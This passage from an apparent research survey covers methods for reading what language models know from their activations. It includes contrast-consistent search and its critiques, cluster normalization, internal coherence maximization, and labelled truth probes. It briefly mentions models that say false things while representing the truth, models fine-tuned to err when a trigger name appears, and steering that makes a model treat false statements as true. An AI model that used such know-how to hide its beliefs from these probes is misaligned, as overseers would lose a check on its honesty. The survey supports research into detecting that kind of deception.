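| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 83.7 |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. For the other five models, CCS was 4 points more accurate on average than the calibrated answers. Burns and colleagues put the standard error from sampling test questions at no more than about 0.8 points, so sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. But the difference varied greatly between models. CCS was 12.7 points more accurate on T5 and 2.2 points less accurate on RoBERTa. The average gain on the four models other than T5 was less than 2 points.

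The accuracy of CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt. Its standard deviation across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

The labelled probe was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS on average, so CCS missed a good deal of the linearly readable information about the answers in the activations. Training CCS on all ten datasets at once raised its average accuracy only slightly, to 71.5 per cent, but raised its accuracy for T0 from 77.6 to 84.8 per cent.

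### Does CCS only recover the model's output?

A probe that only repeated the model's answers would give no evidence about latent knowledge. Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS does this, using a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They gave it Amazon product reviews with the label ("positive" or "negative") in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end, so the model's output at the last token should contain little information about whether the label was right. Predictions based on that output were 71.6 per cent accurate, while CCS reached 93.7 per cent using the activation at the same token.

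In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS also worked better on activations from the middle of the network than on those from the end. If CCS depended on the model's output, we would expect the activations closest to the output to work best.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites CCS and other studies as evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. The DeBERTa result supports this view, but it comes from a single dataset and a setup that the model's training had not prepared it for.

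### Transfer to other tasks

A probe could also score well by learning something specific to one dataset, such as which of the two labels is more often correct. To test this, the researchers trained CCS on each dataset and applied the probe to all the others, including tasks with different answer words. On most datasets, transferred probes were about as accurate as those trained on it directly. Probes trained on Amazon reviews were 71.8 per cent accurate on average across the datasets, 0.6 points above the average without transfer. Burns and colleagues suggest that true and false answers may differ more clearly in the activations when the task is easy.

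These results suggest that the models have a direction related to correct answers that is common to many tasks. But even in these tests, the researchers centered the activations of each dataset separately, so using the direction on a new task still required a set of unlabelled contrast pairs from that task.

### Few examples and clustering

CCS often needed little data. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, averaging the results over 32 random selections for each number. More pairs helped, but even a single pair sometimes gave good results, though this varied widely between datasets. In these tests, they used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset. Finding that prompt requires labels, so someone without labels may get worse results.

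The researchers also tried an even simpler approach, *contrastive representation clustering*. It subtracts the centered "No" activation from the centered "Yes" activation of each pair. In the example with cats and arithmetic, this gives

(0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2) and (0, −1) − (0, 1) = (0, −2).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts have in common, such as their topic and length. If truth accounts for most of what remains, the differences should form two groups, one for each possible answer.

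The first version of the method finds the first principal component of the differences and splits them at zero. As noted earlier, rescaling a coordinate can change that component without changing the model's predictions. The second version avoids this problem by searching for a direction along which the scores *s* form two tight groups. It minimizes

*R* = [var(*s* below 0) + var(*s* at or above 0)] / var(all *s*).

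The scores −3, −1, 1 and 3 have a variance of 1 on each side of zero and 5 overall, so *R* is (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. The scores −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 form much tighter groups, so *R* is about 0.005. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves *R* unchanged.

Both versions were about 70 per cent accurate on average, a point below CCS. But on T0, the principal component reached 65.3 per cent and the search for two groups reached 79.0 per cent. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a *salient* feature, meaning that it accounts for much of the variance. Their conclusion applies to the differences within contrast pairs. In the original activations, the topic or the final word may vary far more than truth does.

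### The misleading prefix

CCS would be most useful when a model represents the correct answer but outputs a false one. To create such a case, Burns and colleagues put a series of questions with absurd answers before each prompt. One answer gave human life expectancy as 10 years, and another placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They expected the models to imitate the false answers.

Most of the models were barely affected. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, and the labelled probe's accuracy rose from 89.8 to 90.1. The activations therefore still contained information about the correct answers, and CCS could find it when the output was less reliable.

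It is less clear that UnifiedQA was imitating falsehoods. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the drop may have occurred because the input was unusual rather than because its answers were false. They also examined which words the model found most probable on film reviews. Without the prefix, the top words were "positive" and "negative". With it, many were irrelevant, including numbers like those in the prefix. They regard this as some evidence of imitation, but a model can copy the format of earlier answers without imitating their falsehood.

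The result also depended on which activations CCS used. The figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which received the whole text, including the proposed answer. With activations from the decoder, which is closer to the output, the prefix lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, almost as large a drop as for the zero-shot answers.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledged

CCS can succeed only if some direction in the activations separates true texts from false ones. Burns and colleagues note that this requires a model that can evaluate whether a text is true and does so while processing it. A model might be able to check a sum, for example, but not do so when the sum merely appears in its input. The researchers could not say exactly when both conditions hold.

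Their experiments covered only questions with two possible answers, one of them clearly correct. They left extending the method to other questions, making its probabilities more accurate and closing the gap to labelled probes for future work. They also proposed adding more consistency conditions to the loss. Negation is a weak constraint, since many ways of dividing statements into two groups besides true and false would satisfy it. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Varma, 2024) presents later work at DeepMind on how serious this problem is.

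Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test. They warned that the method might need changes to ensure it finds whether a text is true rather than what the model would say about it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* later provided a partial substitute, with models fine-tuned to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Like CCS, the study's most successful probe used contrast pairs, but it learned from labels.

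## Why unsupervised probes can find something other than knowledge

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to rate one text in each contrast pair as true and the other as false. A probe can satisfy this rule without tracking truth, for example by answering "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to all others. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this problem is general and constructed datasets on which CCS and similar methods found something other than the right answers.

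### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains a number. Now suppose that a probe gives the "Yes" text the probability *p*⁺ = *h* and the "No" text the probability *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Substituting these into the two losses gives

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0 and min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)² = min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0,

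because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always zero. The averaged answer is ½[*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)] = *h*. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is *h*. A real probe's sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as we like.

The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be altered to give any other set of answers to the questions without changing its loss. The alteration replaces *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ wherever the two sets of answers differ.

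This proof requires a small correction to the original confidence loss, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. The pair (0.9, 0.2) has a confidence loss of 0.04, but subtracting each probability from 1 gives the pair (0.1, 0.8), which has a loss of 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues use min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺, 1 − *p*⁻)², which is 0.01 for both pairs.

The paper acknowledges that its theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute *h* from the activations, and even if one can, training may not find it. Still, because such probes exist, a low loss alone is not evidence of knowledge. The feature CCS finds depends on which features a linear probe can compute from the activations and which of those training favours.

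### Random words and a stated opinion

To see what training favours in practice, Farquhar and colleagues used three of the original datasets: film reviews, encyclopedia topics and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The models were T5, Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions) and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they tested the first principal component of the differences within pairs, and *k*-means, which sorts these differences into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS probe with the lowest loss.

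In the first experiment, half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". On film reviews with Chinchilla, every unsupervised method's accuracy at classifying the review fell to 50 per cent. The principal component and *k*-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100 per cent accuracy. Probes trained with labels remained accurate, so the activations still contained the right answers.

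The random word did not always mislead the unsupervised methods. On encyclopedia topics, the right answer was more prominent than the random word in Chinchilla's activations, and the principal component and *k*-means still found it. Flan-T5 was also less affected, although some CCS probes trained on its activations learned the random word.

The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. It ended with a question about the model's own view. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5, but Flan-T5 showed a similarly clear effect only after several repetitions.

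### How a word in both texts can mislead a probe

These results are puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same random word. A probe that reads only that word would give both texts the same probability, which violates the consistency rule. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Language models seem to have separate directions for combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two features is present. Suppose that one coordinate of an imaginary layer records such a combination of the label and the random word:

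| Label and random word | Activation | After separate centering | After centering within each word group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Positive, shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Negative, shed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The "positive" and "negative" texts each average zero on this coordinate, so centering them separately, as CCS does, changes nothing. A probe that uses this coordinate gives opposite answers for the two texts in every pair, as CCS requires. But it classifies every review followed by "banana" as positive and every review followed by "shed" as negative.

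A similar combination may explain the results with Alice. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not know whether the probes found a representation of her opinion. The feature could instead encode only whether the two sentiment words in the text, each "positive" or "negative", match. The experiment therefore shows that the methods missed the review's sentiment, but not that they found a simulated character's beliefs.

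### An implied opinion and the wording of the prompt

A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice named the topic of a text. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted her wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The principal component and *k*-means remained accurate on both company texts and other topics.

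This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each text ended with a statement of what Alice says, which is arguably true if it gives the answer she would choose. The result also varies between models. Probes on Flan-T5 were accurate with either version of the prompt, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on any of the three models they tried.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts without a planted distractor. They compared a plain prompt with two others on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One added instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. The other attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, both longer prompts raised accuracy, especially for the principal component and *k*-means. The differences were less systematic on the other two models.

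Laurito and colleagues' results on Mistral-7B, with a similar dataset, make it less likely that the instructions made Chinchilla evaluate the answers more carefully. A labelled probe was 81 per cent accurate with all three prompts, so the answers were equally easy to read from the activations. But the principal component's accuracy rose from 66 per cent with the plain prompt to 79 per cent with either of the others, and CCS's accuracy rose from 66 per cent to 73 and 76 per cent. The wording apparently changed how prominent the answers were. Someone without labels would have no principled way to choose the best prompt.

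### Why CCS and principal components agree

Although CCS uses the logic of negation and finding a principal component does not, Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. For example, two methods that were each 80 per cent accurate and made independent mistakes would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of questions. This result is only suggestive, because the extra agreement could also arise if both methods tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

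Scott Emmons had drawn a similar conclusion from Burns and colleagues' figures earlier in 2023. He noted that the principal component performed roughly 97 to 98 per cent as well as CCS. He attributed most of CCS's performance to the contrast pairs and thought standard unsupervised methods could achieve the rest.

Laurito and colleagues show why the methods are so similar. Let *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ be the scores of the two centered activations in a pair along some direction. The variance of their difference, which the first principal component maximizes, is

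E[(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)²] = E[(*s*⁺)²] + E[(*s*⁻)²] − 2E[*s*⁺*s*⁻],

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency.

Schouten and Bloem tested what each loss contributes by training probes on Llama-2-7B with both losses or only one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over different random starting points.

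| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

A probe trained on the confidence loss alone does nearly as well as one trained on both losses, while one trained on the consistency loss alone does little better than chance. Schouten and Bloem tested whether the confidence loss serves only to rule out a probe that always outputs 0.5. They prevented that solution in other ways, by fixing the length of the probe's weight vector and excluding directions along which the training data did not vary. With both changes, consistency alone still reached only 58 per cent on IMDB.

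If activations hardly vary along a direction, every score is close to zero and every probability close to 0.5, so the consistency loss is small whatever the direction represents. For example, if both texts in a pair score 0.1, each gets a probability of 0.525. The probe gives them the same answer, yet the consistency loss is only 0.0025. The confidence loss rules out such directions by favouring large scores, but this also steers the probe towards high-variance directions, whatever they represent. On IMDB, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. The probe can therefore learn a prominent distractor, such as Alice's opinion, instead of knowledge.

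### Solving for the direction exactly

Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be relative: along a good direction, the sum of the two scores in a pair should be small compared with the scores themselves. Their main method keeps only the last term of the variance formula. If *X*⁺ and *X*⁻ are the matrices of centered activations for the two groups of texts, it solves

*Mv* = μ*v*, where *M* = −(*X*⁺ᵀ*X*⁻ + *X*⁻ᵀ*X*⁺).

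Each solution *v* is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue μ. If *v* has length 1, μ equals −2Σ*s*⁺*s*⁻, summed over all pairs, so it is large when the two texts in each pair have scores of large magnitude and opposite sign.

This can give a different answer from the principal component. Suppose that along one direction each score is 3 or −3, independently of the other. The variance of their difference is 9 + 9 = 18, but the average of −2*s*⁺*s*⁻ is zero. Along another direction, the scores are always 2 and −2, in either order. The variance is then 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, but the average of −2*s*⁺*s*⁻ is 8. The principal component would be the first direction, although only the second always gives the two texts in a pair opposite scores.

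Something like this seems to have happened when the researchers used activations at the full stop that ended each text. The principal component was 51 per cent accurate on statements about cities and 53 per cent on Amazon reviews, while the new method was 99 and 93 per cent accurate. So contrast pairs are not always enough for a standard method to succeed, despite the average results Emmons pointed to.

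The eigenproblem always has the same solution for the same data, whereas the result of CCS can depend heavily on its random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS probes at the answer token were between 49 and 90 per cent accurate, with a median of 86. The new method reached 82 per cent. A variant that divides by the variance, and so does not favour prominent directions, reached only 73 per cent on SNLI but performed similarly to the new method on most datasets.

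Fry and colleagues (2023) also replaced the loss in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. Their version produced nearly the same weights as CCS with one setting and seemed to be more accurate with another, even though, according to Farquhar and colleagues, its probabilities clustered around 0.5. This makes it harder to regard a CCS probe's outputs as the model's degrees of belief.

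Eigenvalues can also show that a dataset contains more than one contrast. In COPA, a test of common sense, the user asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. Two eigenvalues stood out. The first eigenvector was only 53 per cent accurate and tracked whether the event in the answer was pleasant, such as whether guests were gracious or went hungry after the host served dinner. The second was 70 per cent accurate, slightly better than the best CCS probe, but identifying it as the direction related to the right answers required labels.

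### Could one list every truth-like feature?

In a post accompanying the CCS paper, Burns anticipated that a model might represent several things that behave like truth, but suggested there would be few enough for people to list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. The eigenproblem provides a ranked list of this kind, at least for directions a linear probe can read.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of truth-like features would be short. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs would largely obey the rules of logic, including any rules a later method might require in addition to negation. Nobody has counted such features in a large model, so the disagreement is partly empirical. Even with a short list, researchers would need a way to tell the model's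 knowledge from its representation of, say, expert opinion, and the two would agree on most questions that people can check.

Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

Negation can add further directions that a probe might find. Schouten and Bloem varied the country in statements about cities and whether the statements were negated, and they found three perpendicular directions. One tracked whether a statement was true, another whether it would be true without the negation, and the third whether it contained a negation.

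### Removing distractors by clustering

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training the probe. Their method, *cluster normalization*, averages the two activations in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and then centers the activations for the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each group. In the earlier example, pairs ending in "banana" would form one group and pairs ending in "shed" the other. This removes the misleading coordinate, as the last column of that table shows. The contrast between true and false should survive, because it cancels out in each pair's average and so cannot affect the grouping.

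The table shows accuracy in per cent on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77 | 77 |
| Principal component | 51 | 68 |
| Principal component with cluster normalization | 81 | 69 |
| Labelled probe | 94 | 85 |

The method recovered much of the accuracy lost in the test with random words, but made almost no difference to the principal component in the test with Alice. Only a few of the ordinary CCS probes in that test had learned her opinion, so most failed for some other reason. With other models, Alice's opinion misled the probes more often, though less than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

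Cluster normalization did not reduce the effect of prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues do not claim that the method can distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character the model simulates.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the probe with a search for a coherent set of labels. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), gives a set of labelled examples the score

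*U* = α Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples) − *I*.

The sum measures how well the language model predicts each label *y*ᵢ from the other examples and their labels. *I* is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true". α sets the balance between the sum and *I*.

The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it selects an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, it may still keep the change, with a probability that decreases over time, which helps it escape from poor early labels. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

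| Task | CCS (%) | ICM (%) | Training on supplied labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| More helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The supplied labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual human judgements for Alpaca. ICM performed nearly as well as the correct labels and better than the human judgements. Its large lead over CCS is harder to interpret, because ICM trained the language model itself, while CCS trained only a linear probe on the model's activations.

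The logical rules contributed less than the mutual predictions. Without the rules, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

ICM can find a concept only if it is already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by asking a model to judge which of two poems was better, where the hidden criterion was a mention of the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing. The task was designed to be impossible without labels, but it leaves open what happens when the desired concept is present and another is more salient. Wen and colleagues present mutual prediction as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection, but Alice's opinions might also predict one another well.

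### Tests with more realistic data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this and two other difficulties on Llama 3.1 models. They compared CCS and principal components with *bootstrapped prompting*, a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. They also trained probes with labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers, hoping that the probes would transfer to harder tasks.

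The first difficulty was salient distractors. Each prompt gave one correct and one incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2, so only some irrelevant features reduce accuracy severely. Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve results in the test with the professor.

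Natural distractors were harder to avoid. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, the answers from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Probes trained on the easy task had the same problem. Only *ensembles*, which combined many principal components, avoided it. But ensembles failed on a second dataset, where the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. On that dataset, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

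The second difficulty was unbalanced data. Separate centering works only if the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts each include both right and wrong claims. In the previous section's example, if the right answer to every question were "yes", all "Yes" texts would have the activation (5, 1) and all "No" texts (−5, −1). Centering would then set every coordinate to zero, removing the information about truth along with the information about the final word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, had already reported that imbalance can make CCS fail.

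Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and principal components performed much worse when every maths solution in the training set was correct than when the data was balanced. To their surprise, both methods did at least as well with only incorrect solutions as with balanced data. It is unclear why the two extremes differ.

They also trained the methods to recognize malicious sequences of computer commands, a task for which most real training examples would be harmless. When 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were harmless, only the probe trained on number comparisons achieved an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. Their blog summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that performance was already low with balanced data because of distractors such as the length of the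 answer.

The third difficulty was questions without a correct answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to opinions. They measured

relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*),

where *G* is the set of scores for the maths solutions and *X* is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. If the maths scores are all 1 or −1, in equal numbers, and the political scores are all 0, the result is 100 per cent. If both sets have the same distribution, it is 50 per cent.

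Some methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of those that used no labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60 per cent. Some unsupervised methods had learned to separate maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the liberal answers as correct.

Combining unsupervised training with labels from the easy task helped in some tests, as did ensembles, but neither helped reliably. In most of these tests, the researchers used labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true", as Burns and colleagues did. A real user would have no labels for this step or for detecting failures. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on labelled datasets with the difficulties the methods are expected to face in use.

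## Truth directions learned from labelled statements

Methods that use no labels can't reliably distinguish truth from other prominent features. An alternative is to train a probe on simple statements that people can label confidently, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and hope that the direction it finds also separates true statements from false ones when nobody can check them. This approach depends on the direction transferring to new topics, new sentence forms and situations in which the model's output is wrong.

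### Simple statements about cities, words and numbers

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of statements from fixed templates. The statements located cities, translated Spanish words into English, or compared numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The researchers used versions of LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and chose facts that these models had very probably learned. They also added negated statements, pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and more varied statements from earlier work.

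A probe trained on such statements might learn how probable the text is instead of whether it is true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85 for statements about cities. For the negated versions it was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text without factual content that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on Spanish words, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two conflict. The models' activations therefore contain information about truth beyond the probability of the text.

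To find out where the models store this information, the researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The answer changed most when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), or at the very end of the prompt. The probes read the activation at the full stop.

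In the two larger models, the first two principal components separated true from false statements within each simple dataset. The direction of separation often, but not always, matched between datasets. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model. For statements about cities and their negations, the directions were opposite in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, at right angles in later layers, and finally the same.

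Probes also transferred between very different topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words. This accuracy required training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that training on opposites stops the probe from relying on features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other.

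### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark next tested whether the models use these directions. They showed a model two labelled statements about Spanish words and a third without a label, then measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" as its next token. Before the model answered, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. The effect on false statements is

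(*D*\* − *D*₋) / (*D*₊ − *D*₋),

where *D*₋ and *D*₊ are the average differences for unaltered false and true statements, and *D*\* is the average for false statements after the change. If *D*₋ is −0.6, *D*₊ is 0.6 and *D*\* is 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with as much confidence as it labels genuine ones.

The table gives the effect on false statements for directions from logistic regression (LR) and from the difference of class means (DM).

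| Training data | 13B, LR | 13B, DM | 70B, LR | 70B, DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The directions could also change the models' judgements from true to false. With the difference of means from statements about cities and their negations, the effect was 0.97 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.95 in the larger one. The directions influenced judgements about Spanish words even though none of the training sets mentioned them.

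The difference of means had a much larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, although the probes were about equally accurate. Logistic regression optimizes a direction for reading a concept, which can differ from the direction along which the network shifts it. The way the researchers set the step size magnifies the difference in effect. They scaled every direction so that adding it gave the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. Adding the difference of means moves the average false activation exactly to the average true one. A direction at an angle θ to it reaches the required score after moving the activation only cos²θ of the way along the line between the two averages, or a quarter of the way at 60 degrees, and it also moves the activation sideways.

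A theorem by Belrose and colleagues gives another reason to expect the difference of means to matter. If the two classes have the same average activation, the best linear probe gives the same output for every activation. The difference of means is the only single direction whose removal makes the averages equal.

But a large effect does not prove that a direction represents truth. The direction learned from likely and unlikely text had an effect of about 0.7 in both models, although it classified many statements badly. Its effect may be large because truth and probability nearly coincide for the Spanish words in the test. Marks and Tegmark also note that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with such uncontroversial statements.

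### Why a probe can fail on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that a truth classifier trained by Azaria and Mitchell on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions. They approximated the activation for a statement as

*a* = μ + τ*t*_G + τ*pt*_P,

where μ is the average activation for its topic and sentence form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The *general truth direction* *t*_G always points from false to true. The *polarity-sensitive direction* *t*_P does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. The product τ*p* records whether the statement would be true without the word "not", which is one of the directions that Schouten and Bloem also found.

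Suppose that *t*_G is (1, 0), *t*_P is (0, 1) and μ is zero:

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Training a difference-of-means probe on the first two rows gives the direction (1, 1), which separates those statements perfectly but gives both negated statements a score of zero. If *t*_P were twice as long, the same procedure would give the direction (1, 2), with scores of −3 for "Paris is not in Japan" and 3 for "Paris is not in France". The probe would then classify every negated statement incorrectly. Training on all four rows gives the direction (1, 0), which separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements.

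The formula also fits the rotation that Marks and Tegmark observed between layers. Affirmative statements separate along *t*_G + *t*_P and negated ones along *t*_G − *t*_P, and the dot product of these directions is ‖*t*_G‖² − ‖*t*_P‖². It is negative when the polarity-sensitive direction is longer, zero when the two are equally long, and positive when the general direction is longer. So the rotation is what we would expect if the model first computed whether a city and a country belong together and later accounted for "not".

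Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions by least squares, mainly in an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Along *t*_G, true statements separated from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, across both affirmative and negated statements. Along *t*_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements on new topics and close to 0 for negated ones. To isolate the variation related to truth, they then averaged the centered activations of true and false statements separately in each dataset. Two principal components accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance in these averages, but only about 10 per cent in the original activations. Adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" did not produce a third prominent component. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral families.

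When the training data included both affirmative and negated statements, ordinary logistic regression was 94.6 per cent accurate on new topics. The researchers' own method, which combines *t*_G with a direction that detects negation, reached 93.9 per cent, and contrast-consistent search reached 84.8 per cent. So the choice of training statements mattered more than using a specialized probe. But after the researchers removed both truth directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. The direction it found did not transfer to other topics, so some features are related to truth only within one subject.

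### Truth directions in weaker and stronger models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. With Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance on any topic. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with that model's instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that the models, rather than the probes, caused the earlier failures.

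Their criterion for success was only an AUROC above 0.5. In the formula above, this tests whether the general direction outweighs the polarity-sensitive one, so a model can fail it and still have a general direction. Bürger and colleagues found one in LLaMA-2-13B by training on both kinds of statement. The models differ in training data as well as capability, but the trend agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes transferred better in larger models.

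The directions come from the models' training. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, probes for statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model trained to predict text can learn to represent truth because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Recognizing whether earlier statements are true then helps to predict later ones. A one-layer transformer trained on such text memorized individual facts within a few steps, then more slowly learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions. This demonstrates one possible mechanism, though large models may also have others.

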